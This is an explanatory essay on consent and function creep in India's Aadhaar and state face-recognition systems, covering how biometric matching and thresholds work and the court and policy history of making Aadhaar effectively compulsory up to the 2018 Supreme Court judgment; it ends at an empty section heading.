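# Consent and Function Creep in India's State Biometric Systems

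## How do biometric checks work, and what do consent and function creep mean?

Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number that the Indian government issues to residents and links to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Ranganathan, in *The Economy (and Regulatory Practice) That Biometrics Inspires*, dates the project to 2009 and says it aims to give all residents identification. Parliament passed a law to govern it in 2016. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs Aadhaar, calls it the world's largest biometric identity system. UIDAI (2026) counts about 1.34 billion live holders, more than 170 billion checks to date, and over 3,100 benefit schemes that rely on it.

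Indian governments introduced Aadhaar, and later several face recognition systems, as voluntary conveniences. Many of these became required for food, wages, fuel subsidies, tax registration or schooling. Supporters say they cut fraud and paperwork, while critics point to people who lost benefits they were entitled to when a check failed. To weigh these claims, readers need to know what happens during a check and have a working definition of consent.

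### The steps of a check

The process begins with enrolment, when an operator photographs the person's face and irises and scans their fingerprints. Ranganathan explains that software then compares the new biometrics with every other entry in the database to catch anyone enrolling twice.

Biometric software usually compares data extracted from pictures rather than the pictures themselves. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the usual sequence for faces. A detector finds the face, straightens it and shrinks it to a square, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A second program turns that square into a list of numbers called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates despite changes in light, expression or age. Templates need protection because a skilled attacker can turn one back into something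 resembling the original face.

Later, at a ration shop or on a phone, the person gives an Aadhaar number and presents a finger, an eye or a face. This step, called live capture, can fail immediately if the lens is out of focus or the software finds no usable features. A liveness check then looks for signs of a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. For fingerprints, UIDAI's software examines the image of the finger as well as its minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, according to Oneindia's *How fingerprint-based Aadhaar authentication cuts down chances of spoofing bids*.

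If the capture passes, software compares the new template with the stored one and produces a similarity score. It typically treats the two lists of numbers as points in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance or angle between them. The National Academies warn against reading the score as a percentage or probability, because one developer's scale may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 19,000. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90 percent chance that the faces belong to one person.

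The system's owner chooses a threshold, and the system accepts scores at or above it and rejects lower ones. Aadhaar's basic service returns only a yes or no, so a shopkeeper who receives a "no" cannot tell whether the customer is an impostor or the right person whose score fell just short.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false match occurs when the system accepts two different people as one, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise the rightful holder. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. For example, a hypothetical system with a threshold of 0.6 wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 1,000 and wrongly rejects 1 rightful holder in 100. Raising the threshold to 0.7 might cut false matches to 1 in 10,000 but increase false non-matches to 3 in 100. Only a better algorithm, sensor or photograph can reduce both errors together.

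A single accuracy figure is therefore not very informative. Testers usually fix the false match rate and then report the false non-matches at that setting. For example, slides hosted by the US standards agency NIST give the false rejections in an early Aadhaar fingerprint trial at a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. Since January 2025, every biometric device used with Aadhaar must have passed a false-rejection test on at least 5,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *L1 biometric device certification now mandatory for Aadhaar authentication*.

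A false match in a welfare scheme harms the treasury, or the person whose ration someone else collects, while a false non-match harms the rightful holder being checked. At a false non-match rate of 1 percent, the system would turn away 100,000 of every 10 million rightful holders at the first attempt. Some would succeed on a retry, and others would need a fallback, meaning another way to get the service. If neither works, an entitled person goes without, which is called an exclusion error. India's Public Accounts Committee, a parliamentary body that examines government spending, heard in 2025 that verification failures were common, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*.

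Some people are more likely to fail a biometric check than others. In a written answer to the Parliament of India, the government attributed many fingerprint problems to old age and manual labour, which wear the ridges down. Old people and labourers are also among those who most need welfare. In face recognition, false non-matches usually result from ageing, injury, bad light, or a subject who looks away or moves. The National Academies report higher false match rates among women, the very young and the very old, and, for many algorithms, among South Asians, although the gaps are shrinking. A threshold tuned on other populations may therefore let through more impostors in India than the vendor's figures suggest.

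### Authentication and identification

Everything so far concerns authentication, a one-to-one check of whether a person matches the record under the identity they claim. Identification is a one-to-many search for the records that a face or fingerprint most resembles. The National Academies sum up authentication with the question "Are you who you claim to be?" and identification with "Is this person known to us?"

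The same software can verify a claimed identity or search a database, but the risk of a false match grows with the number of comparisons. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number of strangers in the database, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − f)^N, assuming the comparisons are independent. With f at 1 in 10,000, an impostor at a ration shop has a 0.01 percent chance of passing. A search of the same face against 10,000 strangers at the same threshold has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false match. Against a million strangers, the expected number of false matches is 100.

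An operator who wants few false matches must therefore raise the threshold, and will miss more true ones. The National Academies consider this trade-off acceptable for many uses, even with several hundred million faces, because the highest score among strangers rises slowly as a database grows, just as the tallest person in 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in 1,000. Identical twins are an exception that no threshold fixes. The best algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots, but the photographs were standardised, the people in them were cooperative, and everyone searched for was in the database. Accuracy drops sharply with blurred or angled images like those from street cameras.

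Criminal investigators often search without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 20, and an officer picks from the list. It returns a full list even when the person sought is not in the database. In that case everyone on the list is the wrong person, and only the officer's judgment keeps them from becoming suspects. Indian police searches have also produced false matches, which a later section describes.

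Authentication and identification also differ in whether the person has to take part. A one-to-one check begins only after someone claims an identity, which gives them at least a moment to decline. A one-to-many search can run on a face that a camera recorded from across the street.

### Where AI enters, and how much Aadhaar uses it

Modern face checks use AI to produce templates and detect fakes. Researchers at Facebook showed in 2014 that a deep neural network, trained on many varied photographs of each of several thousand people, handled changes in pose and lighting far better than older methods. According to the National Academies, suppliers largely dropped their hand-built techniques over the following decade. One vendor's error rates have roughly halved each year since 2017, but an operator benefits only after it buys the new version and runs it on its own images.

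UIDAI (2025) announced that it had developed its face software in-house using machine learning. It also added machine learning to the fingerprint liveness check, so AI is now used in many Aadhaar transactions that don't involve a face photo.

Aadhaar handled about 100 million authentications a day in September 2026, and UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). That total includes one-time passwords sent to a phone and checks of a name or birth date, which don't use biometrics. UIDAI (2025) counted 186 million face authentications in August 2025, or 8.4 percent of that month's 2.21 billion authentications. The share had been about 3 percent a year earlier.

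We have no official figure for the share of Aadhaar authentications that used a face in 2026, but we can estimate it from running totals. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Sets New Benchmark* (2025) put the total at 2 billion face authentications on 10 August 2025, and IANS's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox* (2026) reported that it had passed 5 billion thirteen months later. That is about 230 million a month, or between 8 and 10 percent of all authentications. The share is far higher in some services. Indian pensioners must periodically prove that they are alive, and UIDAI (2025) reported that almost 60 percent of the digital certificates they generated for this in November 2025 used face authentication.

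### Function creep

UIDAI launched face authentication as an alternative for people who had trouble with fingerprint scans, according to Biometric Update's *India registers over 1B Aadhaar face authentications as adoption grows*. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions* (2025) approvingly reports that medical colleges were using it to mark attendance by the summer of 2025. Critics use the term "function creep" for this sort of spread, which supporters call adoption.

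The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but nobody had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change must be one of kind, so ten times as many people using Aadhaar for the same purpose would not count. It must also go unrecognised as a change of kind. For Koops, this second condition separates function creep from innovation, because people did not get the debate the change called for.

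Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI ethics, objects that the term "function creep" makes repurposing sound like an accident. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* argues that designers build such systems to take on new uses, and that creep is how the systems normally work. Aadhaar's history lends this objection some support. Ranganathan documents that as early as December 2009, a UIDAI committee described a platform for both government and commercial service providers. UIDAI still describes Aadhaar as "purpose-agnostic" and keeps no record of why anyone authenticates. This policy protects privacy, since no central file shows what each person used the number for, but it also means UIDAI can't tell from its own records when a scheme has put the number to a new use.

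Still, Koops's definition of function creep depends on whether a public debate took place, and a plan in a technical committee's report does not count as one. The definition therefore fits Aadhaar even if the planners foresaw every later use.

In the Indian cases, creep takes three forms:

- New purposes: a system does something it was not introduced to do, as when a remedy for worn fingerprints becomes an attendance register.
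- New users: other bodies gain access, as when a company begins to rely on a number that the state created for residents.
- New compulsion: the purpose and the users may stay the same, but people lose the ability to say no.

The first two have long been discussed in the literature. *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places* (Brey, 2004), a study of police cameras in Tampa, Florida, lists both, along with larger databases and new settings. It does not list compulsion, perhaps because people walking past the cameras had never had a choice. Narrower definitions also leave compulsion out. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) defines creep as the unintended use of data for another purpose. Under that definition, making an optional identity check compulsory for the same ration at the same shop would not count as creep, because the purpose is unchanged, even though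 this change matters most to the person in the queue.

### Consent and the cost of refusal

Consent is valid when it is free, informed, specific and revocable. It is free if the person could refuse without suffering for it, and informed if they knew, in a language they understand, what the operator would collect and who would receive it. It is specific if it covers a stated use, so agreeing to a face check for a pension does not permit a police search. It is revocable if the person can withdraw it later and have the operator stop. Revocation is harder with biometrics than with a password, because nobody can change a fingerprint after a leak. A later section examines the separate standard set by India's data protection law.

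A tap on a screen can record agreement without meeting these conditions. According to UIDAI (2026), a user registers on the Aadhaar app by entering their Aadhaar number, agreeing to the terms and privacy policy, choosing a SIM card and performing a face authentication. Whether that agreement is free depends on facts outside the app. For example, a user who wants to change their address can decline and lose little if a nearby service centre will make the change.

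People have a broad formal right to refuse Aadhaar authentication. The government told Parliament that every organisation must inform Aadhaar holders of alternative means of identification, and may not deny them service for "refusing or being unable" to authenticate. In a narrower statement on welfare in March 2026, UIDAI promised alternatives to people who have no Aadhaar number or cannot authenticate, but did not mention those who refuse.

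A system can formally comply with such rules and still leave people no real choice. A de facto requirement is one that no law imposes but that people cannot refuse without losing a service or spending substantial money or time. It can be detected by comparing two people entitled to the same service, one who agrees to the biometric check and one who declines. The comparison should cover how much more the second person pays, including fares and lost wages, how much longer they wait, and whether they get the service at all. The check remains optional if declining adds two minutes in an airport queue, but it may not if declining means a second trip to a distant office that costs a labourer a day's pay. "Substantial" has no fixed value in rupees or hours, and the same detour can be trivial for a salaried worker and prohibitive for someone paid by the day.

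### The systems covered

- Aadhaar (2009): to give every resident a means of identification.
- Police face recognition in Delhi (2018): to trace missing children.
- Aadhaar face authentication (2021, although UIDAI has also given October 2022): to offer an alternative to people whose fingerprints fail.
- Digi Yatra (2022): to let air passengers pass through airports faster, with a face scan in place of paper documents.
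- Face recognition in welfare (from 2024 in the national nutrition programme): to make sure that rations reach the people registered for them.

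## How did Aadhaar become hard to refuse before the courts ruled?

The Indian government created UIDAI by executive order on 28 January 2009, without an act of Parliament. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, became its first chairman. Ministers had agreed the previous November to put off the question of legal powers, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Finance's report *The National Identification Authority of India Bill, 2010* (2011). The planning ministry told the committee that Britain's decision to scrap its identity cards held no lesson for India, partly because Aadhaar was "not mandatory".

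The project began in March 2006, when officials approved an identity number for families below the poverty line. The planning ministry later said it had extended the scheme to all residents so that agencies would not have to collect data from scratch each time, and to create "links to more and more identity based databases". The government had not decided whether people could still refuse Aadhaar once those links existed.

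### The case for a single number

*Lessons from Aadhaar* (Misra, 2019) cites official estimates that leakage in 2011–12 took 54 percent of India's subsidy for wheat, 48 percent for sugar, 41 percent for kerosene and 15 percent for rice. Some states had more ration cards than households. An ID number linked to one person's biometrics offered a way to expose people who drew benefits twice and officials who drew them for people who did not exist.

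Many poor people also had no identity documents, and could not get one without already having another. The planning ministry told the committee that no single document served as proof of identity across the country, which hurt migrants most. UIDAI let people with no documents enrol if an approved "introducer" vouched for them. In 2012 the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy calculated that Aadhaar would earn the government a real annual return of almost 53 percent, assuming leakage of only 7 to 12 percent of payments.

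In *Identifying 1.3 Billion Indians Biometrically*, Belorgey and Jaffrelot (2021) trace the idea for Aadhaar to the software industry, which wanted a reliable way to identify customers, and argue that finance officials adopted it to cut leakage. The home ministry had a rival project, a card that stored the holder's details on a chip. UIDAI put the records in a central database instead, which made it easy for any authorised office or company to start asking for the number.

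The economist Reetika Khera told the committee that poor families went without rations mainly because the government capped the number of households that could qualify, and that an identity number would not raise the cap. A fingerprint also cannot show whether someone is poor enough to be eligible. Khera's objection weakens the claim that Aadhaar would bring in excluded people, but not the argument that it would remove duplicates.

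### Parliament's committee says no

UIDAI began issuing numbers before MPs had examined the bill. It launched Aadhaar on 29 September 2010 in Tembli, a village in Maharashtra, and planned to cover 600 million people within four years, according to the Ministry of Planning. The bill reached Parliament that December.

The law ministry advised that the government could act without a statute wherever Parliament had not legislated, and could carry out the scheme by publicizing it and persuading people to hand over their details. Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher, replied that withholding services from people who refused to give their biometrics amounted to compulsion. The National Human Rights Commission pointed out that a citizen without an Aadhaar number might lose access to benefits.

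The committee rejected the bill in December 2011 and asked for a new one. It wanted a data protection law first, and criticised the government for approving the scheme without a full feasibility study. It also reported public fear that people without a number would one day lose "food entitlements", and complained that the government had not made clear whether Aadhaar would become compulsory. Four members dissented, including Prem Das Rai, who thought that linking people to a number, and through it to their rights, could transform the country.

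A committee's report does not bind the government, and enrolment continued. The attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, had advised that UIDAI would have to stop if Parliament itself voted against it, but Parliament never held that vote.

### Cooking gas and the first pressure to enrol

At first Aadhaar was one more document that people could choose to show. By June 2012 banks, phone companies and gas suppliers accepted it as proof of identity, according to UIDAI (2012).

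The cooking gas subsidy made Aadhaar, which had been optional, closer to a requirement. Households bought gas cylinders below the market price, and some of the subsidized gas ended up with restaurants and other businesses. *PAHAL (DBTL) Scheme* (2016), a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), describes a 2011 task force that proposed paying the subsidy into Aadhaar-enabled bank accounts instead. The government began this in selected districts in June 2013. After a grace period, customers there paid the full price for a cylinder and got the subsidy back only if they had linked an Aadhaar number.

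No law required anyone in those districts to enrol, but households that declined paid more for every gas cylinder. In an article republished by the Centre for Internet & Society, a Bangalore executive said the only reason for enrolling was to keep getting gas at a reasonable price. By autumn 2013, about 6.8 million of the city's 9.6 million people had enrolled, and most were waiting for the new subsidy payments, according to Citizen Matters' *Demanding Aadhaar to provide govt services is contempt of court*. The outlet also found that people generally believed Aadhaar was already compulsory for all government services.

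### The court's first order, and the exception for subsidies

K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012. On 23 September 2013 the Supreme Court of India, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd) & Anr versus Union of India & Ors* (2013), ordered that "no person should suffer" for lacking an Aadhaar card, even where an authority had made the card mandatory. The order was interim, meant to hold until a full hearing, which did not begin until January 2018.

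The government told the judges that enrolment was optional. But a senior official, quoted anonymously in *Top court says Aadhaar can't be mandatory for availing benefits* (2013), said that this "may not hold for subsidies", the payments that had led people to enrol. The cabinet suspended the link between Aadhaar and gas subsidies in early 2014. When a new government revived the scheme that November under the name PAHAL, customers could join with only a bank account. Officials elsewhere kept asking for the number. In March 2015, judges heard that various authorities still insisted on it and told central and state governments to obey the 2013 order, according to Millennium Post's *No person should suffer for want of Aadhaar* (2015).

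### Investigators ask for the fingerprints

By then the court had also ruled on a request for the database itself. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal police agency, had found fingerprints but no suspect in the rape of a seven-year-old girl in a school washroom in Goa. *Unique Identification Disaster?* (Patil and Desai, 2014) reports that a magistrate ordered UIDAI to hand over data in October 2013. The CBI first sought everything UIDAI held on people in Goa, then narrowed its request to three people. When UIDAI refused, the CBI sent it a disc of the fingerprints and asked it to look for a match.

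This would have turned a system for authentication into one for identification. UIDAI checked for duplicates at enrolment using full sets of prints from a scanner. But prints from a crime scene are usually partial and smudged, and UIDAI said it had no technology for searching with them. On 26 February 2014 the Bombay High Court ordered experts to find out whether such a search was possible.

UIDAI appealed and made a strong argument for limiting the use of its own data. According to the Deccan Herald, it told the Supreme Court that more than 600 million people had enrolled "for civilian application only". It said that agreeing to one search would bring a flood of similar requests, and that using the data for criminal searches went against the reason people had volunteered it. But the case involved a grave crime against a child, and investigators had a lead they could not follow up anywhere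 else.

On 24 March 2014, in *Unique Identification Authority of India vs Central Bureau of Investigation*, the Supreme Court of India suspended the High Court's order and barred UIDAI from giving anyone's biometrics to another agency without that person's written consent. The court also went well beyond the dispute, repeating that nobody should lose a service for lacking an Aadhaar number and telling all authorities to change their forms "forthwith".

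In August 2015 the Supreme Court weakened the ban on sharing Aadhaar information by letting judges direct its use in criminal investigations. Verdictum reports that in 2025 the Bombay High Court held that, under the later Aadhaar Act, biometrics have absolute protection but a High Court may order the release of demographic details.

### Two orders in 2015

UIDAI had issued more than 800 million numbers by August 2015, according to World Privacy Forum's *India's Supreme Court issues interim orders in national biometric ID card case*. When the petitioners asked the court to stop further enrolment, the attorney general replied that about 90 percent of the population already had a card and that the government had spent heavily. His percentage was too high, at least for the whole population, since the government put coverage at 87 percent some seventeen months later. The judges let enrolment continue.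 People had enrolled on the promise that it was voluntary, and the government was now citing how many had done so as a reason not to halt the scheme.

On 11 August 2015, the court ordered officials to advertise that Aadhaar was optional and barred them from making it a condition for any benefit. They could use the number only to distribute food and cooking fuel.

Eight days later the finance ministry sent departments two memos, which the Department of Telecommunications passed on to its offices (*Linking of Aadhar numbers*, 2015). In one, the ministry told departments to pay benefits without Aadhaar wherever the court had not permitted its use. In the other, it told them to keep recording the numbers that people gave voluntarily, so that databases would be "ready for use in case Hon'ble Court permits its use eventually". Departments could follow both instructions without denying anyone a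 benefit, but each number they recorded made it easier to bring in a requirement later.

The government also asked the court to relax the limits. On 15 October 2015, five judges allowed Aadhaar to be used in four more programmes: the rural jobs scheme, which guarantees households up to 100 days of paid work a year; pensions for old people, widows and disabled people; basic bank accounts; and the employees' provident fund, a retirement savings scheme. They repeated that Aadhaar was "purely voluntary" until the court's final decision. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Adherence of the interim orders of Hon'ble Supreme Court* (2015) asked every ministry and state to comply strictly with the court's orders.

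Compliance with the orders on paper was therefore better than critics sometimes allow. But each time the court called Aadhaar voluntary, its order also left the government free to enrol more people, and in October the court widened the list of services that could use the number.

### A money bill

In March 2016 the government, a coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party, put a new Aadhaar bill before Parliament. Yashwant Sinha, of the same party, had chaired the committee that rejected the first bill. An article in The Wire (2016) argued that the new version addressed none of that committee's concerns.

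The coalition had a majority in the lower house but not in the upper house, so it presented the bill as a money bill. The constitution reserves this category for bills that deal only with taxation, government borrowing, public spending and closely related matters, and the Speaker of the lower house decides which bills qualify. The upper house can't block a money bill. It has 14 days to suggest changes, which the lower house may ignore.

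On 16 March the upper house suggested five amendments. One would have let people leave the system, and another would have deleted section 57, which allowed other bodies, including companies, to use Aadhaar. The lower house rejected all five the same day.

The government argued that the Aadhaar bill qualified as a money bill because section 7 lets central and state governments require Aadhaar for subsidies, benefits and services paid from public funds. Critics answered that a phone company's use of the number under section 57 had nothing to do with public spending. The previous government had evidently seen its own 2010 bill as ordinary legislation, since it introduced that bill in the upper house, where money bills cannot start, but the 2010 bill had no clause like section 7. In 2018 the Supreme Court accepted the use of the money bill route, with one judge dissenting.

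UIDAI issued its billionth Aadhaar number in April 2016, within weeks of the vote on the Aadhaar Act. The main parts of the Act came into force that July and September, and ministries soon began to set deadlines.

| Service | What made Aadhaar a condition | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking gas subsidy | Petroleum ministry order, September 2016 | November 2016 |
| Wages in the rural jobs scheme | Rural development ministry order, January 2017 | March 2017 |
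| Employees' pensions | Labour ministry order, January 2017 | January 2017 |
| Food rations | Food ministry order, February 2017 | June 2017 |
| School meals | Education ministry order, February 2017 | June 2017 |
| Tax returns and new tax numbers | Finance Act 2017 | July 2017 |
| Bank accounts | Money-laundering rules, June 2017 | December 2017 |
| SIM cards | Telecom department circular, March 2017 | February 2018 |

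The welfare orders let people without an Aadhaar number keep receiving a benefit by showing another document, provided they had applied for a number. This protected people whom UIDAI had not yet reached, but someone who did not want a number had no way to keep the benefit. After protests over school meals, the government said in March 2017 that nobody would lose a benefit for lack of Aadhaar, but it kept the requirement to enrol.

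The petitioners argued that the 2015 orders still held, so the government could use Aadhaar in six programmes at most and compel nobody. The attorney general replied that the judges had made those orders when there was no statute, and that the orders could not block an act of Parliament. In December 2017 five judges heard both arguments but did not decide between them. Their interim order in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) and Anr versus Union of India* (2017) moved the deadlines for welfare schemes, bank accounts and phones to 31 March 2018, but anyone opening a new bank account still had to prove that they had applied for Aadhaar. The order therefore left compulsion in place, although the court's interim orders of 2015 had ruled it out.

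### Six paragraphs about phones

The demand that people link their phones to Aadhaar had an odder legal basis. The Lokniti Foundation asked the Supreme Court to make phone companies verify every customer, because criminals and terrorists were using SIM cards in false names. The government described a new process called e-KYC ("electronic know your customer"), in which a customer gives a fingerprint or iris scan and UIDAI sends the company their name, address and photograph. The government said this took minutes, compared with a day or two for paper documents. It also said that UIDAI had issued 1.113 billion Aadhaar numbers by 31 January 2017, and that Aadhaar was not mandatory for a new phone connection.

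The Supreme Court of India closed *Lokniti Foundation v. Union Of India & Another* (2017) on 6 February 2017 with an order of six short paragraphs, which did not require anyone to use Aadhaar. The judges expressed satisfaction with the process for new customers and added that within a year "a similar verification will be completed, in the case of existing subscribers". They hoped that the government would take its undertaking seriously.

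The Department of Telecommunications decided that the Supreme Court's words amounted "to a direction". Its *Implementation of orders of Hon'ble Supreme Court regarding 100% E-KYC based re-verification* (2017) required companies to check every existing customer through Aadhaar by 6 February 2018. Customers who bought a SIM card with other documents in the meantime also had to go through the check. After the check, the company sent a text message asking the customer to confirm. If the customer did not answer within three daylight hours, the company was to treat the silence as agreement and replace its records with UIDAI's.

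The department's reading had some basis, since the process the judges had praised did use Aadhaar, and "similar" could mean the same method. But the government had told those judges that customers could still use other documents, and the department removed that choice. The idea also predated the order, as the telecom regulator had written to the department seventeen days earlier about checking existing customers through Aadhaar, in TRAI's *Verification of existing mobile subscribers through Aadhaar based e-KYC services* (2017).

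Officials then repeated the department's reading as fact. A minister told Parliament, in an answer published on UIDAI's website, that the court had directed the use of Aadhaar for this purpose. By July phone companies were repeatedly messaging customers to re-verify, according to India Today (2017). In December the attorney general cited the Lokniti order as the source of the phone deadline, and the five judges extended the deadline without correcting him.

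The judges returned to the point in April 2018, during the full hearing. Scroll.in's *Centre admits there was no Supreme Court order on mandatory Aadhaar-mobile number* reports that the bench told the government, "There was no such direction from the Supreme Court", and that the government conceded this. UIDAI's lawyer then cited national security and the government's power to set licence conditions. The court had suspended the bank and phone deadlines a month earlier, and it struck down the phone requirement that September. By then phone customers had been under pressure for a year to link their numbers.

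### How much did Aadhaar save?

The government defended compulsion largely by pointing to savings, and cooking gas was its main example. The subsidy bill for April to December 2015 was Rs 233 billion lower than for the same months of 2014. CAG's *Report No. 25 of 2016* (2016) attributes Rs 216 billion of this to the fall in oil prices. Only Rs 18 billion, or less than 8 percent, came from customers buying fewer subsidised cylinders, which the auditor credited jointly to PAHAL and a campaign asking better-off families to give up the subsidy.

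The government rejected the comparison, arguing that the bill would have been higher, whatever the price of oil, if oil companies had not blocked duplicate, fake or inactive gas connections. They had blocked 33.4 million, according to a statement reposted by Tax Heal. The objection is fair, because a scheme can save money while prices fall. But blocking an inactive connection saves nothing, because nobody is buying gas through it, and the total did not show how many of the blocked connections had been in use.

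Estimates of the annual saving depended heavily on their assumptions. The petroleum ministry assumed that each customer outside PAHAL would have bought 12 subsidised cylinders a year, while the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) used the national average of 6.27, as Firstpost's *Stop quibbling, PAHAL has scythed subsidy bill but glitches remain* explains. The oil companies also used 6.27, but they multiplied it by the previous year's subsidy of Rs 338 a cylinder instead of the current Rs 169, and arrived at Rs 51 billion. After correcting the subsidy and adding the give-it-up campaign, the CAG got Rs 35 billion.

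More than half of that corrected sum, Rs 18 billion, was subsidy that the government no longer paid to customers who had not joined PAHAL but kept buying gas at full price. In October 2015, 17.2 million customers were outside the scheme, according to CAG's *Self-selection in Subsidy* (2016). The auditor accepted that some were fakes or duplicates. Others may have been real households that had not managed to link an account, but the reported savings include both groups. A later section covers people who lost food through the same kind of exclusion.

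It is also doubtful how much of the gas saving came from Aadhaar, since customers at the time could join PAHAL with only a bank account.

The most famous savings figure was larger but less well supported. In April 2017 the government told the Supreme Court, citing a World Bank report, that Aadhaar could save $11 billion a year. Gopal Krishna, a civil liberties campaigner, traced the number to a four-page study that gave $11.3 billion as the total value of the payments, with no claim about savings. The Wire asked the Bank about the figure for its article *The Curious Case of the World Bank and Aadhaar Savings*. The Bank replied that its footnote was incomplete and should have cited two more papers, but it did not share its calculation.

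One of those papers studied smart cards that did not involve Aadhaar, as *Aadhaar's $11-bn question* (Dreze and Khera, 2018) points out. The study is still good evidence for biometric payment. Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues ran a large randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh and found that the cards, which stored the holder's fingerprints, cut leakage from the rural jobs scheme and got wages to workers faster. The state achieved this while still paying workers who had no card.

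## What did the Supreme Court decide in 2017 and 2018?

When the government took its savings claims to the Supreme Court, the court had not yet settled whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. The attorney general had argued in 2015 that they did not, relying on judgments by an eight-judge bench in 1954 and a six-judge bench in 1962. Smaller benches of the court have to follow larger ones, so the main Aadhaar case waited until nine judges could consider the question. Meanwhile, two judges decided a dispute about tax.

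### Tax numbers

The Finance Act 2017 added section 139AA to the income tax law. From July 2017, people eligible for Aadhaar had to give their Aadhaar number to file a return or apply for a Permanent Account Number (PAN). The PAN is a tax identifier that Indians also need for many large transactions. Anyone who already had one had to link it to Aadhaar or lose the PAN.

On 9 June 2017, Justice A.K. Sikri (2017), writing for a two-judge bench in *Binoy Viswam versus Union of India*, upheld the Aadhaar requirement for tax. The government said it had found more than 1.1 million duplicate or fraudulent PANs, which people could use to hide income. The petitioners answered that duplicates made up only about 0.4 percent of individuals' PANs, but the judges thought the problem large enough to justify the rule. They also held that the court's earlier interim orders did not stop Parliament from imposing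 the requirement.

The judges rejected arguments based on equality and the freedom to carry on a business, and left the privacy question to the larger case. According to the headnote on AIR Online, they partly suspended the penalty of losing a PAN until that case ended. People without an Aadhaar number could keep their PANs, but people who had one still had to link it to their PAN.

According to a later Madras High Court order published by Indian Kanoon, the result was that Aadhaar enrolment was voluntary, but the tax law made the number compulsory for taxpayers. Parliament can leave an ID optional in the law that creates it and then require it in any number of other laws.

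### A right to privacy, with room for welfare databases

On 24 August 2017 all nine judges held that the constitution protects privacy as "an intrinsic part of the right to life and personal liberty" (quoted by EFF, an American digital rights group). They overruled the two old judgments on this point. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud's lead opinion, for four of the nine, said that the state could limit privacy if it had a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

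The ruling rejected the attorney general's argument but did not go against Aadhaar. The court accepted that a state may have good reason to collect data to keep scarce welfare money from going to ineligible people. The nine judges also disagreed about how strictly courts should review a law that limits privacy, which let the judges in the Aadhaar case choose between two tests. Some of the nine judges' language supported strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law, and some supported a looser test of whether the law is just, fair and reasonable.

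### The proportionality test

Five judges ruled on the Aadhaar Act on 26 September 2018. According to People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*, Justice Sikri wrote for himself, Chief Justice Dipak Misra and Justice A.M. Khanwilkar, while Justice Ashok Bhushan wrote a concurring judgment. Justice Chandrachud dissented.

The Supreme Court of India's majority began with a concession. Although the Act calls enrolment voluntary, they wrote, Aadhaar "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who wants a benefit covered by section 7. They therefore had to decide whether the state could justify the compulsion. Having found that the Act met the need for a law, they applied a test with four parts:

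1. The measure must have a legitimate goal.
2. It must be a suitable means of reaching that goal.
3. No less restrictive measure may be equally effective.
4. It must not have a disproportionate effect on the person whose right it limits.

On the first, the government had plenty of evidence. Its welfare schemes cost about 3 percent of GDP. The national auditor had reported 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states in 2000, and a 2005 Planning Commission study estimated that almost 17 percent of subsidised grain leaked through "ghost" cards. The majority noted that even the petitioners did not seriously question the government's purpose.

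These reports are good evidence of leakage but weaker evidence of how much of it fingerprint checks could stop. In one report, a worker in the rural jobs scheme worked one day, officials recorded 33, and someone pocketed the wages for the other 32. The worker was a real person, so an identity check would not have exposed the fraud, though paying wages into the worker's own account might have made it harder.

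The majority dealt with suitability briefly. Section 7 requires people to prove their identity to receive benefits, and many poor people had no passport or tax card.

The judges gave the third part, necessity, a single paragraph. Because of past malpractice, they concluded that "there is no alternative measure with lesser degree of limitation", and they added that the petitioners had failed to suggest one when asked. Yet two paragraphs later they recorded the petitioners' argument that "there are various other methods available for identification". They did not compare Aadhaar with any of those methods, such as smart cards or better audits of ration shops.

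The majority were much stricter about exams. The government wanted students' Aadhaar numbers partly to stop impostors from sitting exams for other people. The majority replied that schools could easily prevent this by other means, so insisting on Aadhaar would fail the legal test. If they had examined the ration shop in the same way, the government would have had to show why a photograph or a local list could not work there.

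### Weighing privacy against food

The majority called the fourth part the most important. First they weighed privacy against the public interest in stopping leakage. They considered the intrusion minimal because UIDAI collected only basic personal details and biometrics, and did not ask about religion, caste, income or health. UIDAI also did not learn why someone was authenticating, which in their view ruled out profiling.

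The judges then weighed a person's right to privacy against the same person's right to food, shelter and work. They reasoned that both rights rest on human dignity, and that a poor person who gives up a little privacy for a reliable ration gains more dignity than they lose. They denied that a government that provides welfare may "rob that person of his liberty".

This is the most persuasive part of the judgment if one accepts that leakage was keeping food from the poor and that Aadhaar would get it to them. But the two rights conflict mainly because section 7 makes people give up some of one to exercise the other, whereas someone who collects grain with a ration card exercises both.

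### The failure figures

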